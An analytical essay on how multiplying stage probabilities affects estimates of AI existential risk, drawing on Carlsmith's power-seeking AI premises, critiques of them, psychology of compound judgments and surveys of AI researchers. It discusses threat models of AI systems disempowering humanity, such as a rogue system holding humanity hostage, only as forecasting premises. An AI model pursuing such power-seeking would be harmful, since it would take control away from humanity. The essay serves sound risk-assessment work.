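Suppose that each of six stages has a 90% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all six is then 53%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% for each stage, to avoid sounding overconfident, gets 26%. Each estimate is only ten percentage points too low, but the product is about half what it should be.

More stages make the understatement worse. If an event with a 90% chance is split into 24 conditional steps of equal probability, each step needs a probability of about 99.6%. Someone who gives each step a seemingly high 95% ends up with 29% for the event.

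Soares thinks this is roughly what happened to Carlsmith. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step drift towards 50% on each, so *n* steps tend to give about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worries that the number of premises mostly determined his estimate.

Carlsmith's own check is evidence against this charge. He redid his estimate with three premises instead of six. If his probabilities had been drifting towards 50%, the product should have risen sharply, but it fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. This is only modest evidence, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent with it.

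Soares tried a similar comparison on himself. In the three-premise version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that his answer would be lower with six premises, and it was. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy.

The two sets of probabilities conflict if taken literally. Soares gave premise 2, strong incentives, a probability of 100%, so assuming it should not change his other probabilities. Yet his probability that alignment is much harder was 95% without that assumption and 90% with it. However, he chose the numbers off the cuff and rounded them to the nearest 5%, and rounding alone could account for the whole gap between 77% and 69%.

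Timidity can also raise the product, because it pulls the estimates for unlikely stages up towards the middle. If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 20%, the whole path has a chance of about 1 in 16,000. A forecaster who says 30% for each gets a figure about eleven times too high. Timidity would therefore make Carlsmith's estimate too low only if his premises deserve high probabilities, and he and Soares disagree about whether they do.

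### Routes outside the chain

Multiplying stages gives the probability of only one path to an outcome. Carlsmith acknowledged this when he called his estimate a lower bound, but a reader can easily mistake his 5% for the whole risk. Arbital notes that one of Silver's stages for Trump's nomination turned out to be unnecessary. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he faced no convention fight in the sixth.

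Soares thinks some catastrophes will fail to meet one of Carlsmith's conditions in a strange way. In the example he finds most plausible, people accidentally deploy a misaligned system that doesn't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith answered that most of his premises are hard to avoid. For example, almost any AI takeover scenario includes a trillion dollars of damage. He doubted that scenarios outside the chain made up anywhere near half of the risk. If they made up half, his total would be about 10%.

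The forecaster Eli Lifland, another reviewer, objected that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system, or group of systems, will disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy such a system. He compares this to planning for a win in a board game. If that state is hard to reach, the later premises may deserve very high probabilities, because one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Readers who consider one system at a time will tend to miss this, and many will find a very high number overconfident anyway.

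Carlsmith replied that a full account of good outcomes would have to cover misuse of AI, disasters unrelated to AI and much else outside his subject. He agreed that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems.

Lifland's probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He expected to say 35% to 40% if he weren't restricted to Carlsmith's path. The other routes, which for him include any catastrophe that AI brings about, therefore added five to ten percentage points. Most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, about 25 points, comes from giving the same six premises different probabilities.

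### Ten stages to transformative AGI

A longer chain drew the same charge in 2023. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. It concerns the arrival of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which would make it relevant to the first link in an argument like Carlsmith's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten stages:

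| Stage (by 2043) | Probability given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies hugely expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
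| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to avoid it. They say they estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and that they would otherwise have given cheap, efficient chips a substantially lower probability. Conditioning also lowered some of their later probabilities, because they expect more danger from regulation, war and engineered pandemics in a world on course for transformative AI. Updating on the earlier stages therefore doesn't always raise the probabilities of the later ones.

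Still, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum found estimates that did not seem to account fully for the earlier stages. One thought a 30% chance that war derails progress was reasonable if most advanced chips still come from Taiwan, but pointed out that the estimate is conditional on an enormous expansion of chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be anchored too much to where chips come from today.

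Another critic argued that several of the stages are not separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for scarce chips and smarter AI can work with clumsier robots. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its average. That chance is one half, but requiring all five quantities to be above average gives 1 in 32, or about 3%. Using conditional probabilities doesn't help, because the chain still gives the chance that all five are high, and the sum can be high even when one of them is low.

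The last five stages also allow for events that could derail progress but not for events that could speed it up. A commenter suggested three events that could speed it up: an international race, an economic boom that brings much more money into the field, and an expensive early AI that makes the missing discoveries itself. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world that was behind schedule back on schedule, there is about a 14% chance that at least one does. Since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that 99% of worlds are behind schedule, the estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it still rises to about 3%. Sanders conceded that they had not allocated any probability to such scenarios, and that doing so would be very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

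This is the most damaging reply because it works with the original ten numbers unchanged. It also shows how sensitive a very small product is to an added route. A route with a 3% chance would barely change Lifland's 30%, but it is several times the size of the whole 2043 estimate.

### In defence of multiplying

The chain rule is a theorem, so if a product is too low, either some of the numbers that went into it are too low or the stages leave out some of the ways the outcome could happen. A critic who says only "multiple-stage fallacy" has not said which. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had called his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work a ridiculous example of the fallacy. (Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later.)

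Kaufman replied that he had conditioned on the earlier steps and had said so in a footnote. For example, he estimated the chance that his cryonics company would fail assuming that society had not collapsed. He had also looked for other routes and found none likely enough to matter. He gave physical revival, as opposed to a computer simulation of the brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He admitted that his first version had too many catch-all categories for "other" failures, which together came to 75%, and said he had since fixed this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had hoped to sign up.

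Kaufman conceded that it is really hard to imagine three surprising events and then think as if one had seen them happen, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an update Kaufman might have missed. If a frozen body survives intact for long enough, against the odds, cryonics may have become a big and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival.

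Kaufman's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had declared a fallacy based on two examples, one of which nobody could check yet. He offered a counterexample from business. To estimate how many website visitors will buy something, companies routinely multiply the shares who get through each step, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure. The example somewhat favors the method, because a company can measure each step on thousands of past visitors. Still, in the discussion under Kaufman's Facebook post on the subject, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used this approach all the time.

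Splitting an outcome into stages can also reveal that it depends on more conditions than it first seemed to. Carlsmith's example in his reply to Soares is the claim that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone estimating that probability should break it into parts. He thinks arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain, and that a good breakdown shows all of them and no more. If one underlying fact would explain several stages, the forecaster should make that fact a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner", with a separate estimate of his chance of winning if he was not.

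### The same errors in reverse

The Effective Altruism Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all the conditions must hold for a catastrophe, with one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough. The same kinds of error can make disjunctive models like Soares's overstate risk. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 2%, the chance of at least one is 18%. If each is instead given a modest-sounding 10%, the estimate rises to 65%.

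A hidden common cause can also make an estimate that assumes independence too high. Suppose the six events in the two worlds described earlier are separate routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. Each has a 50% chance by itself, so treating them as independent gives a 63 in 64, or 98%, chance of disaster. The correct figure is 73%, because all six routes quite often fail together in the safe world.

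This is why Soares was unimpressed when Carlsmith restated his argument so that humanity survives if any one of the six premises fails. Answers close to 50% on each premise then push the chance of survival towards 63 in 64. (Carlsmith said he had meant the restatement as a check on a different problem, that people think it virtuous to give low probabilities to any claim they read.) Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare his estimate with a chain in which every stage has to go well for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

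Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but did not accept that survival needs all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He and Soares each object that the other's chain leaves out other routes to the outcome. If a forecaster works through both chains and finds that they imply a 5% and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, at least one of them is badly wrong or leaves a lot out, but the forecaster can't tell which from those figures alone.

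Pessimists can also commit the original fallacy without writing down any numbers. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, one character argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems are more powerful than humans, and that people will not get all two dozen solutions right on the first try. The other character asks whether this is a multiple-stage fallacy too. If the training that solves one problem tends to solve the others, the chance of solving them all could be high.

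### The dispute since 2025

The argument flared up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and gave five reasons why catastrophe might not happen, each supposing that the earlier ones had failed:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
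- Better alignment methods make them safe (70%).
- Near misses alarm people into shutting them down (60%).
- The systems are unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The remaining risk is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%. He called that figure insane, meaning that nobody should accept such a risk. He estimated a further 8% risk from misuse.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards failed, and he thought the next one still had a decent chance of working. He said Silver's stages were different because if Trump had passed the first three, he would very likely pass the rest. He also noted that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all.

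Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying one has conditioned on the earlier stages is not enough, and accused him of all three errors Yudkowsky had identified. Harms particularly disliked the review's appeal to "the outside view on each step", meaning a judgment from general considerations without the details of the case. He illustrated the problem by applying this approach to humanity's chance of surviving a century with superintelligence. If 99% feels about right for any given year, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%. But a society that had already survived for 67 years would presumably have learned how to live with the technology, so its chance of surviving the 68th should be well above 99%.

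Harms also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages omit or underweight, including a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage and a gradual loss of human influence to AI that no single system causes. Some of these may belong in a different estimate, since Bentham's Bulldog was calculating the risk from misalignment.

The charge about updating seems stronger. Bentham's Bulldog gives better alignment methods a 70% chance of success, the same as he gives ordinary training. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he thought, and a world that has deployed misaligned systems is probably less careful than he hoped. Lowering the chance that better methods succeed to 50% and the chance of a shutdown to 40% would raise his total from 2.6% to 6.5%. He could reply that researchers will try much harder once the easy methods have failed, which would justify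 keeping the 70%. The rules of probability can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how alignment research works.

### Checking the chain as stages come true

Yudkowsky's use of the market price suggests a test that does not depend on anybody's theory of AI. When a stage comes true, its probability becomes 100% and the forecaster's other numbers already determine the new estimate. For Carlsmith's 2021 chain the results are:

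| Premises that have come true | Probability of the whole path |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| 1 | 7.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 9.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 24.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | 95% |

Suppose a forecaster holds these numbers, learns that premise 1 has come true and nothing else important, and now estimates the risk at 25%. Then the original conditional probabilities did not reflect what the forecaster really believed. If they believe the risk is 25% assuming premise 1 is true, their original estimate should have been 65% × 25%, or about 16%.

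A test for incoherence has to compare a person's conditional probabilities with the same person's later estimate. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance in March 2016 and market prices implied 74%, but the traders had never agreed to Silver's numbers. Their disagreement suggests that Silver was wrong, but it doesn't show that he would have contradicted himself.

Real news that a stage has happened also includes details such as when and how it happened. Carlsmith's premise 1 only has to come true by 2070. If it comes true in 2030, the remaining stages have forty years to happen, but if it comes true in 2069, they have one. The 7.9% is an average over all those dates, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, raise the estimate after an early arrival and lower it after a late one. The forecaster may also learn from how the stage happened, for instance whether the first such systems were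 easy to control.

The table helps to interpret the rise in Carlsmith's own estimate, which was above 10% by May 2022. Even complete certainty about premises 1 and 2 would have raised the probability of the six-premise path to only 9.9%, so faster progress in AI and stronger incentives to build it cannot by themselves explain an estimate much higher than that. If his estimate was far above 10%, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises or given more weight to routes outside the chain.

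A researcher can use the test before a stage comes true by asking a forecaster to imagine learning tomorrow that it has, and to estimate the final outcome directly, without looking at the chain. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the question would be how likely transformative AI is by 2043 if the algorithms exist, the systems learn faster than humans, and running one costs less than $25 an hour. Their remaining seven numbers imply about 10%. For Bentham's Bulldog, it would be how likely a catastrophe is if superintelligent agents exist and ordinary training has failed to make them safe. His remaining numbers imply 9.6%, and if his direct estimate would be much higher, his overall figure of 2.6% is too low.

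## Common errors in conditional and compound judgments

Many forecasters who multiplied the probabilities they gave for each stage would probably get a different number from their direct estimate of catastrophe. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1970s, mostly with questions unrelated to AI. They have found several distinct errors, which don't all bias estimates in the same direction.

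### Scenarios that seem likelier than their outcomes

Two events can't be more probable together than either is alone. People who judge the combination more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well each description fits Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

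Expertise did not help much. When 103 hospital doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, 91% on average ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more, but 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got the Linda problem wrong.

One objection is that people may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". So Tversky and Kahneman ran a version without the word. Students picked a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was RGRRR. Another was GRGRRR, which adds a G to the front and so can't turn up unless RGRRR does. Of the students playing for real money, 65% picked GRGRRR.

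The result most relevant to AI forecasts comes from 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their geometric mean estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The combined event was given more than three times the probability of the suspension alone, although no individual contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions.

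Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first estimate raises the second. If so, someone in the earlier two-event example who thinks P(B|A) is 40% would estimate P(A and B) at more than the correct 20%. The causal link seems to matter. When asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age.

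Direct estimates of a detailed AI scenario are therefore likely to be too high. Multiplying stage probabilities prevents the conjunction fallacy, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors. But a persuasive causal story can still inflate a stage's conditional probability, and in a chain like Carlsmith's, each stage helps cause the next.

### Compounding too little

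Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices suggested that they estimated the probability of the combination as too close to the probabilities of its components, overestimating the chance that all of the events would happen and underestimating the chance that at least one would.

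Compound probabilities are easy to misjudge. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, all seven happen 48% of the time. If they each have a 10% chance, at least one happens 52% of the time. Betting on at least one of the 10% events is therefore better than betting on all seven of the 90% events, even though 90% sounds much more promising than 10%.

People tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen. Carlsmith's whole path requires six things to happen, so this error would make a direct estimate of it too high. Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises corrects for this. But a direct estimate of AI catastrophe by any route also depends on the probability that at least one of many things happens, which people underestimate, so the net effect is unclear. This underestimation can also occur within a single stage. AI systems might disempower humanity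 in many ways, and someone who doesn't add them up will give premise 5 too low a probability.

### Unpacking and support theory

People also neglect possibilities that nobody mentions. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches, such as the reasons a car won't start. Some people saw a full tree and others saw one missing several major branches. Those with the incomplete tree should have counted the missing cases under "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what had been left out. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two.

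Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is:

$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Support theory assumes that describing an event in more detail, or "unpacking" it, usually increases its support. The details may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or draw attention to ones they already knew. Unpacking can therefore change a person's estimate even if they learn nothing new about AI. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has 9, which makes the probability of catastrophe 10%. If somebody lists several routes to catastrophe and their support adds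 up to 2, the probability rises to 18%. If somebody instead lists ways things could go well, with a total support of 18, it falls to 5%.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found large effects of this kind among doctors. They described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians and asked each about one of four possible outcomes. The average answers were:

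- dying in hospital: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for one to ten years: 55%
- living for more than ten years: 69%

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. When 149 medical students each judged either the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay or the chance that the patient would die during it, the averages were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts for two alternatives.

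Each doctor judged only one outcome, so the total doesn't show that any of them was incoherent. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) had the same people judge all the alternatives. They told 115 people that a fictional student had majored in one of four social sciences, and asked for the probability of each major given a course the student had taken. Only seven people gave totals of 100% or less. The totals were higher when the course fitted all four majors well. Similarly, news of a powerful new AI system could make several incompatible futures all seem more likely.

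Support theory suggests that splitting AI catastrophe into stages will tend to lower its estimated probability, which is in line with the multiple-stage complaint, while listing routes to disaster will tend to raise it. Unpacking an event means listing alternative ways it could happen. A chain instead lists requirements that must all be met, and the catastrophe is avoided if any one of them fails, so a six-premise chain effectively unpacks survival. A direct question that mentions neither stages nor routes does not unpack either outcome.

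These tendencies have exceptions. In some experiments, unpacking an event into unlikely examples made people judge it less probable. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people assign to two opposite possibilities sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, contrary to support theory.

### The number of options on the form

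How a researcher divides up the possibilities can influence people's probability estimates even if they remember every possibility. According to Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed option the same probability, and adjust too little.

Suppose a person believes the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but estimates it by starting with equal probabilities for all the options and adjusting only three quarters of the way to 10%. If the options are catastrophe and no catastrophe, they start at 50% and stop at 20%. If catastrophe is one of five options, they start at 20% and stop at 12.5%.

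People will therefore overestimate a small risk when asked a yes-or-no question about it. In a chain of estimates, the pull towards 50% can make the product too high or too low, just as the timidity described in the previous section can.

### Answering a different conditional question

Conditional probabilities seem to be especially hard to judge. Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *In What Sense is P(A|B) P(B) = P(A,B)?*, showed 60 students 20 virtual candies that varied in colour and shape, then asked questions such as what percentage were red, what percentage were red circles, and what percentage of the circles were red. The typical error was about 8 percentage points on the conditional questions and 4 or 5 on the others. This task is much easier than forecasting AI, because the students had just seen the candies.

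Bruza and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people mistake P(A|B) for P(B|A) and conditional probabilities for joint ones. As an example of the first error, Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to premise 5, in which AI systems disempower nearly everyone, given premise 4, which involves a trillion dollars of damage. The reverse probability is about 100%, because disempowering nearly everyone practically guarantees that much damage. Someone who used the reverse probability for premise 5 would raise the final product from 5.1% to 12.8%. Since a later stage often implies an earlier one, reversing the conditional will usually make a stage-wise estimate too high.

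Giving a joint probability where a conditional one is needed makes the final estimate too low. A person who answered the question about premise 5 with the probability that all five premises hold would say 5.4% instead of 40%, and the product would fall to 0.7%. Estimating the probability of catastrophe directly avoids this mistake, unless the forecaster works it out from conditional probabilities in their head.

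A forecaster may make several of these errors at once, and which will be largest cannot be predicted from the psychological research. Whether multi-stage estimates of AI risk are too low overall is an empirical question.

### Noise around coherent beliefs

Some psychologists think much of this incoherence is random error. Costello and Watts (2017) note that the conjunction fallacy helped turn researchers away from the older view of people as "intuitive statisticians" who roughly follow probability theory. They defend a version of that view. In their model, a person judges how probable an event is by recalling cases and counting how often it happened, but misreads each case with some probability d. If the event's true share of the cases is p, the average estimate is:

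$$p(1-d) + (1-p)d = (1-2d)\,p + d$$

The first term covers cases where the event happened and the person read the case correctly, and the second covers cases where it didn't happen but the person misread the case. If d is 10%, the average estimate is 14% for an event with a 5% chance and 86% for one with a 95% chance.

A related model, the Bayesian sampler, attributes the errors to caution rather than misreading. In this model, a person imagines a few cases and adjusts for the small sample. Someone who imagines eight futures and sees no catastrophe shouldn't conclude that the risk is zero. If they add one imaginary case with a catastrophe and one without, they will estimate 1 in 10. With these numbers, the average estimate follows the same formula, with d equal to 10%.

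Both models imply that coherent beliefs can produce a large gap between stage-wise and direct estimates. Suppose someone's beliefs are exactly Carlsmith's six numbers, which multiply to 5.1%, and d is 10%. Their stage estimates will average 62%, 74%, 42%, 62%, 42% and 86%, which multiply to 4.3%. Their direct estimate of the same path will average 14.1%, because noise has a large effect on such a low probability. The direct estimate is more than three times the stage-wise one, and noise alone produces the gap, without a persuasive story or a forgotten possibility.

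The competing accounts differ on what would happen if one person answered the same question many times and the answers were averaged. If people judge by how well a description fits, or neglect whatever it leaves out, they will repeat the mistake each time and the average will still be incoherent. In the simplest noise models, the random scatter averages out and the conjunction fallacy disappears, because the less probable event always has the lower average. The averages are still biased towards 50%, however, so averaging would not close the gap between 4.3% and 14.1%.

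This test is less decisive than it sounds. If single events and conjunctions are equally noisy, a person should rank a conjunction above one of its parts at most half the time, far below the 85% in the Linda experiment. A noise theorist can reply that compound judgments are noisier, but then the average estimates can be in the wrong order too. For example, if two events each have a 10% chance, and the noise rate d is 10% for one and 20% for the other, their average estimates will be 18% and 26%.

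The doctors' estimates for the heart attack patient also look too incoherent for noise alone to explain. With four alternatives, the formula gives a total of 100% plus twice d. It also implies that no average estimate can be below d. Since one average was 14%, d could be at most about 14% and the total at most about 128%. The actual total was 164%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. The 14% is a rough figure because only about 13 doctors answered each question, but neglect of unmentioned outcomes probably accounts for some of the excess.

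### Signs of incoherence in surveys about AI

The clearest examples in AI forecasting come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to four similar questions about disaster:

| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
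| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of human-level machine intelligence is extremely bad (e.g. extinction), assuming that such AI will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

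Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probabilities in the second row should not be higher than those in the first, but their median is twice as high. This resembles the forecasters' answers about Poland, because the narrower question suggests how the disaster would happen.

No respondent saw more than one of the first three questions, so this doesn't show that anybody was incoherent. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the means of random groups this size would rarely differ by as much as 3.2 points, and the smaller 2022 survey had the same two medians. The medians exaggerate the gap, since people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The wording may also justify part of the gap, because "future advanced AI systems" suggests that such systems will exist, and some respondents may have given a probability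 conditional on that.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the others, although Grace and colleagues consider the answers close. Its question assumes that human-level AI will exist, which should if anything raise the risk, and covers extremely bad outcomes in general, yet the mean answer is only 9%. This time the same people are involved, because each respondent got two of the four questions. Partition dependence might explain part of the difference, since respondents had to divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. But some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, and some may expect AI to cause a disaster before it reaches human level.

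The survey's largest discrepancy is between two dates. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the forecast puts it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

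Separate groups answered these two questions, and differences in wording could explain part of the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. But disruption would have to be quite likely to explain the whole gap. If respondents gave machine intelligence an 80% chance by 2115 without disruption, they would need to give disruption at least about a 38% chance to leave full automation at 50%. Some respondents may also have considered when companies would adopt the technology, despite an instruction to consider only what is feasible, or pictured physical work for occupations but not for tasks.

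The questions asked before the one about full automation may also have contributed to the gap. Respondents first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Answering these questions would have reminded them how many separate things full automation requires. If that explains the gap, it is an example of people giving too little weight to how requirements compound until someone lists them.

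Forecasts of dates also depend on whether researchers ask for a probability or a year. Respondents who estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given years reached 50% after 34 years, while those asked when the chance would reach 50% said 17 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates if they first saw example odds for other rare events.

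In the survey, 196 respondents, about 7%, also contradicted themselves within a single question by saying that a milestone was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one. Grace and colleagues removed those answers as errors. Seven of these respondents gave answers that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing the probability among the periods, so at least a few may have misread the question.

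## Combining the stages of many forecasters

In the AI Impacts survey, the sharpest contradictions were between groups who had answered different questions. The way researchers combine many answers into one can also produce contradictions, even when the same people answer every question and none of them makes a mistake.

### Medians that do not multiply

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the probability of A and the probability of B given A, then multiply the two.

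| Forecaster | P(A) | P(B given A) | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

A researcher who wants one number for the group could multiply the median for A by the median for B given A. This product of medians is 1% here. The researcher could instead take the median of the last column, called the median of products, which is 9%.

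All three forecasters are coherent, but a report that gave the group's median estimates as 10% for A, 10% for B given A, and 9% for both would be incoherent, because the first two multiply to 1%. Most of the group doubts A and most doubts that B would follow, but only one forecaster doubts both, and multiplying the medians treats that forecaster's view as the group's.

The product of medians can also be too high. Suppose the three forecasters answer the two questions with 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, so the product of medians is 25%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The forecaster in the middle on both questions gives the combination the highest probability.

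The two methods give the same result if the forecasters are in the same order at every stage, from most to least worried, because the same person is then in the middle each time. The results differ when forecasters are worried about different stages.

### Pooling whole forecasts

A linear pool avoids the problem by averaging the forecasters' whole probability distributions. In the first example, the researcher averages the three probabilities that A and B both happen, 9%, 9% and 1%, and gets 6.3%. The average probability of A is 36.7%. The group's conditional probability then follows by division:

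$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{\sum_i P_i(A)\,P_i(B \mid A)}{\sum_i P_i(A)} = \frac{0.19}{1.1} \approx 17.3\%$$

Here Pᵢ is the probability given by forecaster i. An average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so a linear pool of coherent forecasts is always coherent.

The formula weights each forecaster's conditional probability by how likely they thought the condition was. If each forecaster's estimates are represented as 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 90 of the first forecaster's futures and in 10 of each of the others'. So 90 of the 110 futures with A come from the first forecaster, who thinks B is unlikely to follow. Averaging the three conditional probabilities equally would give 36.7% instead of 17.3%. Multiplying 36.7% by the average probability of A gives 13.4%, more than twice the correct 6.3%.

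The weights make sense if the group starts by treating each forecaster as equally likely to be right. If A happens, the forecaster who gave it 90% has predicted better than the two who gave it 10%, so that forecaster's estimate for the next stage should get more weight.

Pooling can create links between events that no individual believes in. Suppose one forecaster gives both A and B a 90% chance, another gives both a 10% chance, and each thinks that A has no effect on B. The pool gives B a 50% chance overall but an 82% chance if A happens, because A suggests that the more worried forecaster was right. That may be reasonable, but a reader should not mistake it for the forecasters' view of how A causes B. A linear pool also gives a lot of influence to a few people with high estimates, which a median does not. (If some forecasters are incoherent themselves, the researcher also has to decide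 whether to repair their answers before or after pooling.)

### The Good Judgment review

The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report shows how much these choices can matter. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, started the project in 2022. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment.

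In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, estimated the six premises in nearly the same survey that Open Philanthropy had given to earlier reviewers. Good Judgment classed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. It then moved the questions to a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers as a team, and other superforecasters added forecasts. After a last round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast for each question.

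| Premise (each given the earlier ones) | Median of 21 working alone, 2022 | Median of the larger group, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking does a trillion dollars of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 13.5% | 5% |
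| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall answer | 0.3% | 1% |

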